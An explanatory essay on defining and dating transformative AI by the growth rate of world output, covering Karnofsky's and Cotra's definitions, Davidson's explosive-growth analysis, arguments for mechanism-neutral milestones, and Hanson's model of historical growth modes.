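# Economic growth as a mechanism-neutral measure of transformative AI

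## What transformative AI means and how it came to be measured by world output

Transformative AI (TAI) is artificial intelligence that brings about a transition comparable to, or larger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Staff at Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, adopted the term in 2016 for the kind of AI whose risks they wanted to fund work on. It describes a consequence of AI rather than an ability, unlike most related terms, such as artificial general intelligence (AGI, a machine able to do any intellectual task a human can). From 2020, forecasters began to quantify that consequence. In the best-known version, AI is transformative if it makes the world economy grow about ten times as fast as it does now, at 20 to 30% a year instead of roughly 3%. Defining or dating TAI by the growth of world output can be called the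 growth yardstick.

### What world output counts

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of all the final goods and services that a country produces in a year. Statisticians count only final goods and services to avoid counting anything twice. The price of a loaf, for example, already includes the baker's flour. Gross world product (GWP), or world output, is the same measure for the whole world. Tom Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, explains it to lay readers in two equivalent ways. One can add up everything people buy, weighting each item by its value, or multiply the number of people in the world by their average income. Roughly speaking, the two agree because whatever one person spends becomes someone else's income.

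GWP can therefore double because there are twice as many people or because the same people become twice as rich, and historically it has grown in both ways. It can also rise when goods get better but not more numerous, since a better laptop adds more to the total than a worse one.

The money value of output also rises when prices rise, even if nothing more is produced. Economists therefore value each year's output at constant prices and call the result "real" output. If bakers sell 100 loaves at $1 in one year and 102 loaves at $1.10 in the next, their revenue rises by about 12% but their real output rises by 2%. Growth rates in the TAI literature are real, and they usually refer to total output, which grows somewhat faster than output per person because the population is also growing.

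### Growth rates and doubling times

A growth rate is easier to picture as a doubling time, the number of years an economy takes to double in size. An economy that grows at a rate g each year is (1 + g)^t times its original size after t years. Setting this equal to 2 and solving for t gives the doubling time, ln 2 / ln(1 + g), where ln is the natural logarithm. At 3% a year this is 0.693 / 0.0296, or about 23 years. At 20% it is 0.693 / 0.182, or 3.8 years, and at 30% it is 0.693 / 0.262, or 2.6 years.

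Dividing 70 by the percentage growth rate gives a good estimate of the doubling time at 3%, but at 30% it gives 2.3 years instead of 2.6, because ln(1 + g) is close to g only when g is small. For the same reason, a tenfold rise in the growth rate, from 3% to 30%, cuts the doubling time by a factor of about nine. Forecasters use "ten times the growth rate" and "a tenth of the doubling time" interchangeably. The difference is too small to matter given the other uncertainties in the subject, but the thresholds are not identical: doubling every two and a half years takes growth of 32% a year.

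Growth is exponential when the percentage rate stays the same, as in the series 100, 110, 121, 133, 146. It is superexponential when the rate itself rises, as in 100, 110, 132, 172, 240, where it goes from 10% to 20%, 30% and then 40%. World output looks roughly exponential since 1900 but closer to superexponential over ten thousand years. By the estimates in Davidson's full report, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), annual growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% and only a few hundred to get from there to 3%. The early figures are very uncertain.

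Davidson illustrates 30% annual growth by imagining familiar changes happening ten times faster. The electrification of British and American factories and homes, which lasted from 1880 to 1950, would have taken seven years. The first commercial mobile phone went on sale in 1983, cost about $10,000 and gave half an hour of talk after ten hours of charging. By 2021 some 3.5 billion people used smartphones, a change that would have taken four years at tenfold speed. He also suggests that a decade of such growth would contain as much progress as the last hundred years. His own figures imply a little less, since ten years at 30% multiply output by about 14 and a century at 3% multiplies it by about 19, but the order of magnitude is right.

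### Karnofsky's two definitions

Holden Karnofsky (2016) introduced the term "transformative AI" in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which contains none of this arithmetic. He wrote it in May 2016, when Open Philanthropy was about to make the risks of advanced AI a major priority, to explain which kind of AI he meant. He began by asking how many people it would affect and how deeply, as a funder can ask of any cause. Open Philanthropy also practised what it called hits-based giving, accepting a high risk of failure for the chance of a very large effect, so he wanted to know how extreme the effect of AI could be. In US policy, the extreme cases his organisation had discussed were reforms worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year. For AI, he looked to the most significant developments in history, which he thought were the agricultural and industrial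 revolutions, and asked whether AI could match them.

His first definition follows directly. AI counts as transformative if it sets off a transition "comparable to (or more significant than)" either of those two revolutions. Karnofsky thought that this left a great deal of room for judgment, so he added a more detailed definition, which AI satisfies by fitting any one of three descriptions:

1. AI systems are able to do everything that human scientists do, without human help, in developing some other technology that later gets wide credit as the main driver of a transition on that scale.
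2. AI systems are able to perform, unaided and at roughly the cost of human labour, the tasks that in 2016 accounted for most of the world's full-time jobs, or for more than half of its wages, or both.
3. A technology with AI at its centre, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, advances far enough to be the main driver of such a transition.

Neither definition includes a growth rate. The closest either comes to an economic measure is the share of world wages, but that is a test of what AI could do and at what price, so a system could pass it before output changed at all.

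The detailed definition adds less precision than its length suggests. Its descriptions of AI scientists and AI weapons both require a transition "comparable to" the agricultural or industrial revolution, which is the phrase they were supposed to clarify. Only the wage test doesn't rely on that comparison. Karnofsky himself called the definition far from precise. He pointed out that neither of his definitions strictly implies the other, though he expected that anything meeting the detailed one would quite likely meet the conceptual one.

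A later summary, the Alignment Forum's wiki entry *Transformative AI*, simplifies this by saying that TAI refers to effects on humanity, while AGI and superintelligence refer to capabilities. This is a fair account of the conceptual definition but only partly fits the detailed one, because two of the detailed definition's three descriptions depend on what AI systems can do.

The looseness had a practical cost. In 2019 Luke Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, reported that most people who came across the definition took it to mean something much smaller than his organisation intended. He thought the mistake understandable and put part of the blame on the vogue for talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", a phrase that sounds similar and typically refers to a far more modest change. To show the size he meant, he charted six measures of human empowerment and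 well-being across recorded history. The change that followed the industrial revolution was much larger than anything else on the charts, including the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution, both world wars and the later waves of technology that people number as the second and third industrial revolutions. (He left out the agricultural revolution because it mostly happened before there were records.)

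Muehlhauser's remedy was already quantitative, but it used six curves and set no threshold on any of them. It would be much easier to put a date on TAI with one curve and one threshold.

### From a comparison to a growth rate

Output was an obvious candidate for the one curve because it shows the industrial revolution so clearly. According to the Bank of England's explainer *How has growth changed over time?*, world output per person grew by an average of 0.01% a year for nearly three thousand years before 1750. At that rate, it would take almost 7,000 years to double.

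Growth can be measured by its amount or its rate, and the British record shows why the choice matters. According to the St. Louis Fed's *Fruit of the Boom*, output per person in the United Kingdom began its steep rise in the eighteenth century, doubled by 1900, and then rose about tenfold more by the end of the twentieth century. If a transition "comparable to the industrial revolution" meant a comparable quantity of extra output, the twentieth century would qualify several times over. The industrial revolution stands out because growth sped up from almost nothing to a pace that people could notice within a lifetime. On that reading, a comparable event is another large change in the growth rate. Whether that change should be tenfold, rather than fivefold or fiftyfold, depends on how one interprets the earlier jumps in growth.

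Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, added a number to the definition of transformative AI in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). Her four-part draft report estimates when enough computing power to train a transformative system will become affordable. She labelled it a work in progress that did not represent Open Philanthropy's institutional view, and her announcement, *Draft report on AI timelines*, warned that many of the estimates were still in flux.

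Cotra keeps Karnofsky's idea of an impact at least as profound as that of the Industrial Revolution, but makes it precise by defining TAI as "software which causes a tenfold acceleration in the rate of growth of the world ...", assuming that people use it everywhere it would be economically profitable. Ten times a baseline of 2 to 3% gives the 20 to 30% a year that later writers quote. Because of the assumption about use, the definition describes what the software would do under full adoption, which may differ from what statisticians later observe. In a 2021 interview on the AXRP podcast, in the episode *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Cotra gave the same threshold as a doubling time, saying that the economy would double every two and a half years instead of every twenty-five.

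The growth rate plays only a small part in the forecast itself. Cotra told AXRP that she uses a proxy, the date at which someone could afford to train a single model that would bring about the acceleration if many copies of it were used. She estimates how large that model must be by starting from a "virtual human", a system that could do what a remote worker does about as well, as cheaply and as quickly. She and her colleagues believed that such a system would be sufficient for the transition, though perhaps more than was necessary. That belief is a claim about economics, and the calculations about computing power do not establish it.

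Cotra had estimated the probability of TAI at about 50% by 2050 and about 80% by 2100. Davidson considered this high for an extraordinary claim, and in his report he asked whether economic forecasting gave strong grounds to dismiss it. If economists had good reason to expect growth of about 3% a year until 2100, they could rule out explosive growth, and therefore TAI, this century. He concluded from the history and theory of growth that they had no such reason, and that explosive growth by 2100 was plausible but far from certain. His argument depends on defining TAI by its effect on output. If TAI meant only AI able to do most paid work, a forecast of steady growth might count as evidence against it but could not rule it out, since such a system might exist without having much effect on output.

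Davidson changes Cotra's definition slightly. He paraphrases her TAI as AI that drives GWP to grow at about 20 to 30% a year and leaves out the condition about profitable use, so in his version the growth has to happen. His own term, explosive growth, means GWP growth of more than 30% a year and does not mention AI. Growth above 30% with some other cause would therefore be explosive growth but not TAI, while AI that pushed growth to 22% would meet only his paraphrase of Cotra's definition. Treating the two terms as synonyms is usually close enough, but a forecast near the boundary could differ depending on which one is used.

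The older wording remained in use alongside the numerical definition. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *ETAI White Paper* (2024), which calls for more research on AI's economic and social effects, uses the comparison with the agricultural and industrial revolutions and credits it to Karnofsky. It adds that the transition would happen much faster, a condition in neither of his 2016 definitions.

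A numerical definition is harder to water down, because 3% growth is hard to mistake for 20%. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Cotra said that AGI used to mean something very extreme, but that venture capitalists now tend to apply the term to systems like GPT-5. Muehlhauser had complained that the meaning of TAI was being weakened in much the same way.

Three broader reasons support using economic growth as the measure. First, it is mechanism-neutral, meaning that any kind of AI with the stated effect can meet it, whether it is one system or thousands. Cotra told AXRP that the definition was "intentionally agnostic" about everything except the impact. Second, it connects AI to the long history and theory of economic growth. As Cotra described in the Future of Life Institute's interview *Ajeya Cotra on Forecasting Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a forecaster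 can begin by fitting a curve to past growth and extending it, which requires hardly any assumptions about AI. Third, published figures can, in principle, settle whether the threshold has been crossed, although Cotra's wording strictly requires a figure that no statistical office publishes, namely how fast the world economy would grow if everyone who could profit from the software were using it.

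## Mechanism neutrality: defining AI by its effect and not by its design

A milestone is mechanism-neutral if any AI system or collection of systems that has the stated effect meets it, whatever its architecture and whether or not it thinks like a person. One way to test a definition is to imagine replacing an AI that meets it with a completely different AI that changes the world by the same amount. The definition passes if the replacement also meets it. "AI that makes the world economy grow ten times as fast" passes, but "a machine able to do any intellectual task a human can" fails because a set of much narrower machines might affect the economy as much without meeting the definition.

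Most older terms for advanced AI require skill in many domains, but an AI might not need such breadth to be transformative. Karnofsky made this point in 2016 when he compared TAI with three of these terms. Superintelligence, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines it, is an intellect that greatly outperforms humans in virtually every domain of interest. AGI matches humans on any intellectual task. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI), a term from surveys of AI researchers, can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. These definitions set different levels of skill, but an AI could fall short of all three and still set off a change on the scale of the industrial revolution. It could do so by being far better than people in a few domains, even if it were useless elsewhere, as long as they were the right domains.

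Researchers also disagree about how broad an AI's abilities must be to count as human-level. The Future of Life Institute interview with Cotra mentions a survey of about 700 machine-learning researchers that defined human-level AI as machines that do every task better than human workers. That is a much higher bar than doing most professions about as well as a typical person, so dates from surveys using the two definitions are not directly comparable.

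### The argument and its premises

The case for defining AI by its effect assumes that the size of the effect is what matters for planning. This is hard to dispute for a funder deciding whether AI deserves priority at all, as Karnofsky was. The assumption is weaker for someone deciding what to do next, because a surveillance state and a collapse in the demand for labour would call for different responses even if they were equally momentous. Karnofsky wanted to include narrower kinds of AI partly because their benefits and risks could differ from those of superintelligence, but a definition based on size includes them without capturing those differences.

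The next premise is that many kinds of AI could have an effect of that size. Karnofsky imagined systems that read the scientific literature, generate hypotheses and design experiments, and others that accelerate one important field while remaining limited elsewhere. In 2016 he thought it an open question whether AI would advance through many specialised insights or a few broadly applicable methods. The premise holds even if progress comes from broadly applicable methods. Cotra told the Future of Life Institute that the first transformative systems would probably lack some human abilities and have others that humans lack. She guessed that they would know what to do in many situations because they had absorbed more information than anyone could in a lifetime, but would be relatively weak at learning something totally new. Such a system could transform the economy without passing a strict test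 for AGI.

If both premises hold, a definition that picks out one kind of AI will miss the others. How much this matters depends on how likely the others are.

The conclusion that one should define TAI by its effect doesn't quite follow, because one could instead list the kinds of AI that qualify, as Karnofsky's detailed definition does. A list is easier to check, but it is limited to what its author could imagine, while a definition by effect also covers designs that nobody has thought of yet. I think this is enough to favour the definition by effect in a forecast that runs for decades.

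A mechanism-neutral definition also doesn't have to refer to economic output. In *Forecasting Transformative AI: An Expert Survey*, Gruetzemacher and colleagues (2019) defined TAI as AI that significantly transforms society by replacing humans in a large portion of economically useful work, such as 50% or more. Their definition covers AGI, HLMI and sufficiently powerful narrow systems, and it doesn't specify a growth rate. But neutrality can make forecasting harder. The researchers thought their definition was too ambiguous to forecast easily, so they asked about several scenarios and distinguished narrow AI from broadly capable systems, which in effect restored a distinction the definition had been designed to ignore.

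### What neutrality does to a probability

Suppose three independent routes could lead to a transformation by some date, with these invented probabilities: 10% for a single general agent, 10% for a collection of narrow services, and 5% for AI that only speeds up science. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (0.90 × 0.90 × 0.95), or about 23%. A forecaster who defined the milestone as a general agent would correctly report 10%, but anyone who used that figure to plan for a transformation would underestimate its probability by more than half.

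Each figure must be the chance that the route produces the effect, which is lower than the chance that the technology exists. The 10% in the example is a 20% chance of building a general agent multiplied by a 50% chance that it would then transform the world.

Independence is also a generous assumption, since all three routes would benefit from cheaper computing and continued investment. If the less likely routes succeeded only when the most likely one did, the combined chance would be 10%. If no two routes could succeed together, it would be the sum of their individual chances, 25%. Routes that tend to succeed or fail together give a combined chance between 10% and 23%, so a long list of them raises that chance less than independence would suggest.

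Karnofsky's forecast depended on this reasoning. In 2016, he put the chance of TAI within twenty years at 10% or more, and said it was important to his view that there were many possible paths to it, not all of which required replicating most of what human brains do. He also drew on a 2014 survey by Vincent Müller and Bostrom, in which researchers gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2024 (median) or 2034 (mean). He considered HLMI mostly a more restrictive idea than TAI, so a 10% chance of HLMI suggested at least a 10% chance of TAI. This isn't a strict bound, since HLMI might arrive without transforming anything. Karnofsky also suspected that the respondents were answering more or less off the cuff.

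Cotra applies the same logic to dates in her forecast. She based her estimate on a proxy, training one giant model, which she regarded as a brute-force method. TAI would come sooner if a cleverer method exists, so her date is in principle an upper bound, but in practice she treated it as a median because things take time and earlier forecasts of this type had tended to predict progress too early.

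Between 2020 and 2022 her median moved from about 2050 to about 2040, mostly because she came to think that AI might not need to learn new things as efficiently as humans do. Systems that were good at programming because they had already seen huge amounts of code might be enough to accelerate AI research, which would make the remaining advances come sooner. She described this as lowering her bar for what "transformative" means, but she kept the tenfold threshold and changed her view of which systems could reach it. If her milestone had required humanlike learning, this reason would have given her much less cause to move the date.

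### Five cases

Most people picture transformative AI as a single general agent. In that case, the different milestones should be reached at roughly the same time, though a high price can delay the economic ones. In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo imagines a human-level AGI that costs $10,000 per hour of subjective thought. It would pass a test of ability on the day it was finished, but few employers would find it worth the money, so the economy would barely change until the price fell or the AGI's abilities rose.

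In the second case no general agent exists. Drexler (2019) proposed such a model, comprehensive AI services (CAIS), in *Reframing Superintelligence*. In workshop slides from the same year, he reasoned that AI systems come from research and development, which consists of tasks that AI can automate. Automating these tasks, he argued, makes technology improve recursively and leads to services that cover all human tasks, including the development of new services. Generality comes from the range of services, so the "C" in CAIS, in Drexler's words, "does the work of" the "G" in AGI. Agents may be among the products, but progress doesn't depend on them.

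World output counts only the value of what is produced, so it doesn't distinguish between a collection of AI systems and a single agent. Defenders of AGI as a milestone can reply that AGI can include collections too. Davidson's later *Takeoff speeds report* defines it this way, as a system or a collection of systems that can do virtually all cognitive tasks. This definition doesn't depend on the number of systems, but it still requires breadth.

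AI that only speeds up science would not count as HLMI, since it would not automate most professions. Karnofsky's 2021 summary of Cotra's report focuses on a version of such AI that he calls PASTA, which can essentially automate all the human activities needed to speed up scientific and technological progress. Such AI would show up in economic growth once its discoveries became goods and services, which might take a long time. One of Karnofsky's examples from 2016 was a speed-up of science comparable to the Scientific Revolution of the seventeenth century. On Muehlhauser's charts, however, that revolution was much smaller than what followed the industrial revolution, so an AI that only repeated it could be a historic achievement without bringing growth close to 20%.

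A definition that is neutral among kinds of AI still requires saying what AI is. Brain emulations, which are computer simulations of particular people's brains, show why. If firms could copy their best engineers and run the copies at high speed, output might grow explosively. In her Future of Life Institute interview, Cotra gave "mind uploading" as an example of something other than AI that a forecast from historical growth might unintentionally be picking up. But her written definition of TAI says "software", and an emulation is software. Whether an emulation counts depends on what one means by AI, which can't be determined from a growth rate.

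The hardest case for growth as a measure of transformative AI is AI used mainly for surveillance or weapons. Karnofsky's detailed definition includes it, although he added that whether a leap in surveillance would qualify depended on how it turned out. A government could use AI to read every message and watch every street, making itself impossible to remove. World output would include the spending on cameras and computers but not the permanent change in who holds power, so growth might stay at 3% or even fall.

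The growth yardstick is therefore narrower than the concept it stands for. LessWrong's encyclopaedia entry on TAI lists state power, international security and the global economy as channels for its effects, and only the global economy corresponds to output. Broader definitions still include the surveillance case. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) defines TAI as any AI technology or application that could lead to practically irreversible change in most important aspects of life and society. This definition covers more effects than growth does, but it is harder to measure because nobody has a figure for that kind of change.

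### Adoption, regulation and markets

Measuring AI by economic growth gives the same result for any two AIs with the same effect, however they are designed. The result may change if the same AI is used in a different society, because observed growth depends on both the AI and the society. The same software could produce 25% growth in a country that welcomed it and 4% in one that kept it out of hospitals, building sites and banks.

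Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* distinguishes how fast AI's capabilities improve from how fast its impact grows, and argues that either can be faster. If regulation and safety concerns restrict the use of very capable systems, and those restrictions lift over many decades, capabilities improve faster than their impact grows. If more advanced systems are quicker to adopt, impact can catch up quickly.

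Regulation could keep very strong AI tools from making everybody rich. The forum post *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”* discusses the view that governments will stop any AI that isn't politically revolutionary from bringing innovation to things like housing and medicine. Cotra answered a similar worry by saying that AI would go disproportionately to areas with few rules, such as programming, trading and virtual reality, and that designing better robots was also fairly unregulated. She expected the physical economy to lag behind the digital one, but by less than ten years. She may well be right, but her answer relies on a prediction about law and investment, which a mechanism-neutral forecast is meant to avoid.

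Measuring AI by economic growth also assumes that its effects pass through markets. A company could use its best AI to improve its own research while selling the public something only slightly better than its competitors' products, a possibility Cotra discussed with 80,000 Hours. Most of the value of that research would be missing from economic output until it led to new products.

The measure also depends on pace. If AI gradually took over most work and decisions during 150 years of 1% growth, output would rise to about 4.4 times its starting level, but the growth rate would never come close to the threshold. People at the end of that period might still find it absurd to deny that AI had been transformative.

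### Cotra's condition

Cotra's condition about profitable use deals with some of this. She told the Future of Life Institute that developers might use a capable system for other purposes, such as gaining a military advantage. The growth it could have caused if sold in a free market might then never appear.

This condition corrects for what owners choose to do with their AI, such as hoarding it, but the measure still depends on markets. A general agent locked in a defence laboratory counts as TAI if selling it would have had the required effect. An AI that is good only at watching people still doesn't count, because it would not raise growth to 20% even if every willing buyer had it. Kokotajlo's $10,000-an-hour AGI doesn't count either, because it would be profitable to use in few places.

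A milestone is more useful if it can precede the growth itself. Muehlhauser noted that the eventual impact of the industrial revolution may have been essentially guaranteed by 1810, when most of it had yet to happen. Someone hoping to influence the outcome would have needed to know in 1810, and a date based on later growth figures would have come too late.

The drawback is that the milestone then depends on a counterfactual growth rate, which does not appear in published statistics. To estimate that rate, economists would have to work out which tasks the software could do, at what cost, and how the rest of the economy would adjust. They could therefore agree on every published figure and still disagree about whether TAI had arrived.

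The word "profitable" reintroduces some of what the condition was supposed to remove, because profits depend on laws and prices. For example, selling an AI doctor isn't profitable where the law forbids it. If the condition takes existing law as given, the milestone still depends on regulation, but if it assumes no such law, the hypothetical economy is even less like any that people could observe. Wages would also change as adoption spread, so a task worth automating at today's wages might not be worth automating at next year's. The condition also doesn't specify how long adoption may take, though refitting the world's factories would take years.

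The condition brings Cotra's definition close to a capability milestone expressed in units of growth. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* also combines capability with economics, but it starts with capability and adds a test of profit. In the report, AI can "readily" perform a task only if the engineering and changes to working practices would be profitable, and if organisations that prioritised them could finish within a year. Cotra's condition has no such time limit.

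### The case for capability milestones

If the most defensible version of the growth measure is already partly a claim about capability, one could define the milestone by capability outright. The main argument for doing so is that capabilities arrive before their effect on growth. Kokotajlo is concerned with what he calls the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. He points out that faster growth and the point of no return would both be effects of AI capabilities, quite possibly different ones, each with its own delay. Anyone who expects the two to coincide has to show that the capabilities are closely related and the delays similar. For instance, an AI that cost a million dollars a day to run would be too expensive to automate ordinary jobs, but might be affordable as the power behind a political faction.

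Kokotajlo claims only that growth is an unreliable guide to the point of no return, not that the point of no return must come first. Davidson, who has done more than most to connect AI with economic growth, accepts much of this. He calls economic metrics lagging indicators that may change only long after dangerous capabilities exist, and his *Takeoff speeds report* focuses mainly on measures of capability, though it also reports output.

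Capabilities are also closer to what developers control. A company can test a model before releasing it, restrict who uses it, or stop training it, but it cannot decide how fast the world economy grows. Rules for developers therefore have to refer to something developers can find out in time to act on it. Cotra has suggested that companies publish their highest internal test scores at fixed intervals, such as every three months, because a system could become dangerous while only its makers were using it.

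It is hard to know which capability to choose. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that AI systems keep reaching the top of each new set of tests, and that she wasn't confident even perfect scores on the existing ones would show that an AI threatened the world. Proposals for a more general threshold differ widely. Convergence Analysis, a group that studies scenarios for AI, reports that the researcher Ben Garfinkel suggests near-complete automation of tasks as the benchmark for a revolution. It also quotes researchers at the AI company DeepMind, who think rapid social change may begin with AI that outperforms half of skilled adults. Choosing between these thresholds requires a theory of how much ability it takes to transform an economy. Forecasters who use growth as the measure can leave that question open until the effects appear. This is useful in a forecast for 2060, but it is of little help to a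 developer deciding whether to release a model next month.

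## Growth modes: the agricultural and industrial revolutions as the standard of comparison

The agricultural revolution came from domesticating plants and animals, the industrial revolution from machines and new sources of power, and TAI would come from software. Each changes how much people can produce, so we can use world output to compare events thousands of years apart. The economist Robin Hanson, whose work is the main attempt to do this formally, measures output by the number of people it could support at subsistence income, which puts forager and industrial economies on the same scale.

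Nobody kept accounts in 5000 BCE, so figures for that period have to be estimated. The world series in Our World in Data's *GDP growth over the very long run*, last updated in July 2026, starts in 1 CE, too late to cover the agricultural revolution. For earlier dates, Hanson and many later writers relied on estimates by the economic historian Bradford De Long.

### How population became output

De Long (1998), in *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C. – Present*, estimated world GDP by multiplying population by average income. He took the populations from earlier work by the economist Michael Kremer. The income estimates he had went back only to 1820, so he inferred earlier incomes from population growth. Between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War, the world's population grew faster when average income was higher. Each extra percentage point of annual population growth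 went with about $1,165 more income per person, in 1990 dollars. De Long assumed that income had caused the population growth and that the same relationship held in earlier times.

The assumption is Malthusian, meaning that better techniques led to more people rather than richer ones. In comments on Equitable Growth's 2014 reprint of the paper, De Long joked that this lets economists "make data up out of thin air", but he also argued that food must have been scarce, because well-fed populations can grow by about 2.5% a year and the world's population grew by only 0.07% a year from 5000 BC to 1345. Skeletons also suggest poverty, since men in pre-industrial farming societies averaged about 63 inches in height, compared with 69 today.

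On these assumptions, income hardly changes. In De Long's figures, it rises from $340 in one million BC to $512 in 1500, a factor of 1.5, while population rises by a factor of 3,400. Population accounts for about 95% of the growth in output over that period, measured in doublings, and De Long inferred the remaining 5% from population too. So until about 1800, the long series of world output is effectively a population series, and an advance that made people richer without increasing their number would not appear in it.

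The population figures are weak. Newberry (2023), in *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history?*, reviewed the main datasets and found that nearly all of them rest on educated guesses. Demographers usually adjusted earlier estimates, which had been adjusted from still earlier ones, so agreement between datasets is poor evidence that they are right. One influential atlas based its figures for the period before 10,000 BC partly on how densely gorillas live today. Newberry still thought that the data broadly supported two accelerations, one around the start of farming and one around the industrial revolution. Archaeological and genetic evidence independently supports the first.

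De Long also adjusted the modern end of his series. He estimated that about three-quarters of world spending in the 1990s went on kinds of goods that did not exist in 1800, and ordinary statistics don't measure the benefit of this wider choice. His preferred series therefore adds a further fourfold rise in output since 1800, a figure he called somewhat arbitrary. Output in 2000 was 234 times its 1800 level with the adjustment and 59 times without it. Newberry considers the unadjusted series more accurate, but Hanson used the adjusted one.

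### Hanson's sum of exponentials

In Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, David Roodman, who later modelled the same history for Open Philanthropy, credits Hanson as the first to study output instead of population over such a long span. Because of how De Long made the series, that choice makes little difference before 1800. Hanson's contribution was the model he fitted to the series.

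In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), Hanson proposed that history consists of a few growth modes, long periods in which output grows at a roughly constant rate. He revised the paper several times, and the figures below come from the May 2000 version unless another date is given. He used 54 estimates of world output. He kept De Long's figures from 10,000 BC onwards but replaced the older ones with two based on newer population estimates of about ten thousand people in two million BC and half a million in 750,000 BC.

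Hanson's first model adds several quantities, each growing exponentially at its own fixed rate. The fastest-growing one starts negligibly small but eventually overtakes the others and determines the growth rate of the whole economy. Hanson chose the starting sizes and growth rates that minimised the squared errors in the logarithm of output. Four quantities fitted well, with an average error of 1.8%, while three gave a visibly worse fit.

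The oldest term represents hunting and doubles every 230,000 years. Farming, which doubles every 860 years, becomes the largest term in 4700 BC, and industry, which doubles every 15 years, does so in 1903. Another term, which doubles every 58 years, becomes the largest between them, in 1730. Hanson had no natural interpretation for this term and thought it was there only because simply adding farming to industry would make the change from one to the other too abrupt.

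A 15-year doubling time means growth of 4.7% a year, well above the roughly 3% that forecasters of TAI use as their baseline. The 4.7% rate matches De Long's adjusted figures, in which output grew tenfold from 1950 to 2000. The unadjusted figures for the same years give 4.0%.

The model can look strange if taken literally. As Roodman (2020) points out in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, it implies that the growth behind every later revolution was already under way among our ape-like ancestors two million years ago, but was too small to notice. Traced back from 1903, the industrial term falls below one person's subsistence income in the early fifteenth century, so the term makes little sense before then.

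### Fast and slow transitions

To get rid of the unexplained 58-year term, Hanson replaced simple addition with a formula that economists call constant elasticity of substitution (CES). If x is the output of the old mode and y that of the new one, total output is

C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

The power a determines how abruptly one mode gives way to the other. When a = 1, the formula is ordinary addition. As a becomes very large, C approaches the larger of x and y, so the economy switches to the new mode at once. As a falls towards zero, the change becomes extremely gradual. Hanson interprets a value above 1 to mean that the new mode mostly substitutes for the old, and a value below 1 to mean that the two complement each other.

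Differentiating the formula gives the economy's growth rate as a weighted average of the two modes' rates, where the new mode's weight is y^a / (x^a + y^a). A small lead of y over x gives the new mode nearly all the weight when a is large, but when a is close to zero, y must become enormously larger than x before the weight changes much.

With three modes, this version fits about as well as the sum of four exponentials and has the same number of free parameters. Its average error is 1.7%.

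| Mode | Doubling time (sum) | Becomes largest (sum) | Doubling time (CES) | Becomes largest (CES) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| No clear interpretation | 58 years | 1730 | not used | not used |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The power is 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming and 0.094 for the change from farming to industry. Hanson finds this plausible, because farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labour, whereas better farming released workers for industry and industry supplied better tools to farms. Measured in doublings, the change to industry is much slower. Farming's weight takes about 2,400 years to rise from 10% to 90%, which is fewer than three doublings of the farming economy. Industry's weight takes about 430 years,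 from around 1806 to the 2230s, which is nearly seventy doublings of the industrial economy.

On this fit, the industrial revolution was only about half finished when Hanson wrote, and growth should have kept rising towards a doubling of output every 6.3 years, but so far it has not. From 2000 to 2019, output would have multiplied by about 2.7 on the CES fit and about 2.4 on the sum of exponentials, but Roodman reports that it only doubled. His figure includes no upward adjustment for new kinds of goods, which may explain part of the gap.

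### From two or three transitions to a doubling time in weeks

Hanson then asked how fast a fourth mode might grow. He assumed that each new mode's speed-up is drawn at random from a distribution that doesn't change over time, so past speed-ups can be used to estimate the next one. In the CES fit, farming's doubling time was about 250 times shorter than hunting's, and industry's was about 144 times shorter than farming's. He got a third ratio, about 150, by treating the evolution of animal brains, whose maximum size doubled roughly every 34 million years, as the mode before hunting. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by each ratio gives a next doubling time of between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks.

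Hanson called this remarkably precise, but the precision comes from the agreement of three numbers, one of which doesn't measure output. It is also fragile. His other fit, a sum of exponentials, describes the same data almost as well but gives next doubling times of 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years, a roughly eightyfold range. The predicted doubling time therefore depends a good deal on whether the 58-year term was a real growth mode or a patch in the fit.

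The dates are even less certain. If the current mode lasts until it has multiplied output by as much as one of its predecessors did, the CES fit puts the next transition in 1976, 1996 or 2072. The first two dates had already passed when Hanson wrote. Counting only the growth while a mode is dominant moves the dates to 2067, 2075 or 2120. Hanson tested his models by refitting them to the data up to 1900. The sum of exponentials then predicted that output would multiply by 35 during the twentieth century, close to the 37 in his series. The CES version predicted a factor of only 22, mainly because it placed the industrial transition about forty years too late. He concluded that estimates of growth rates were more reliable than estimates of timing.

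Hanson's estimate of the doubling time changed over the years. In June 1998, in *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a short message linking to a web page with his reasoning, he suggested between one month and four years. In the abstract of his December 2000 version, he wrote that the evidence only weakly suggested a doubling time "measured in days". In a later post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he gave about a month and described such figures as very rough guesses.

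Karnofsky discusses the paper in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*. He sees no very strong reason for growth modes to follow any particular pattern in their timing or speed, but considers Hanson's extrapolation a reasonable best guess if they do. That seems right to me. Two transitions between economic modes show that world growth can jump by a large factor, but they are too few to show how large the next jump would be, or that there will be one.

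### Where "tenfold" comes from

None of Hanson's ratios is close to ten. If AI shortened today's doubling time of about 23 years by the same factor as the shift from farming to industry did in his CES fit, the world economy would double roughly every eight weeks. Cotra's definition of TAI requires a doubling only every two and a half years. Measured in doublings of the growth rate, that speedup is less than half the size of one of Hanson's transitions.

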